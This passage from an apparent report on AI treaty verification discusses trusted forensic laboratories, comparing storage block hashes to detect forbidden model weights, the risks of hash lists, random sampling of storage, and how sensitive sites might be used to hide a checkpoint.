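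Building such a place would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", because each side may suspect the other of tampering with the chips. Cankaya proposes that different parties supply separate machines that repeat the same calculation and compare the answers. A forensic laboratory would also need equipment for reading damaged drives, and each side would have to check that equipment for hidden recorders.

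Comparing block hashes reveals much less than copying files, because nobody can reconstruct weights from their hashes. The two sides could do the comparison inside the sealed laboratory, looking for matches with a known model.

Hashes still carry some risk for both sides. Inspectors who already had a copy of a secret document could use its hash to find out whether the host had it too. If the inspectors' list contained hashes of an unreleased model, the host might realize that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a copy. Both sides would therefore want the comparison to report only the matches relevant to the treaty, without showing either side the other's full list.

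Limited sampling is probably the easiest concession to accept. The earlier sample of 300,000 blocks is only 1.2 GB from a 100 PB cluster. It would contain about 24 KB of any particular 2 TB model, which is useless to a thief, and the chance of including any particular 4 KB page of text is about one in 80 million. A military might still object, since some secrets fit on one page. The military could let a program compare the blocks and then erase them before anyone saw them.

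Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at the most sensitive sites, because militaries and intelligence agencies might otherwise oppose the agreement. A government that wanted to hide a forbidden checkpoint would have good reason to choose one of those sites.
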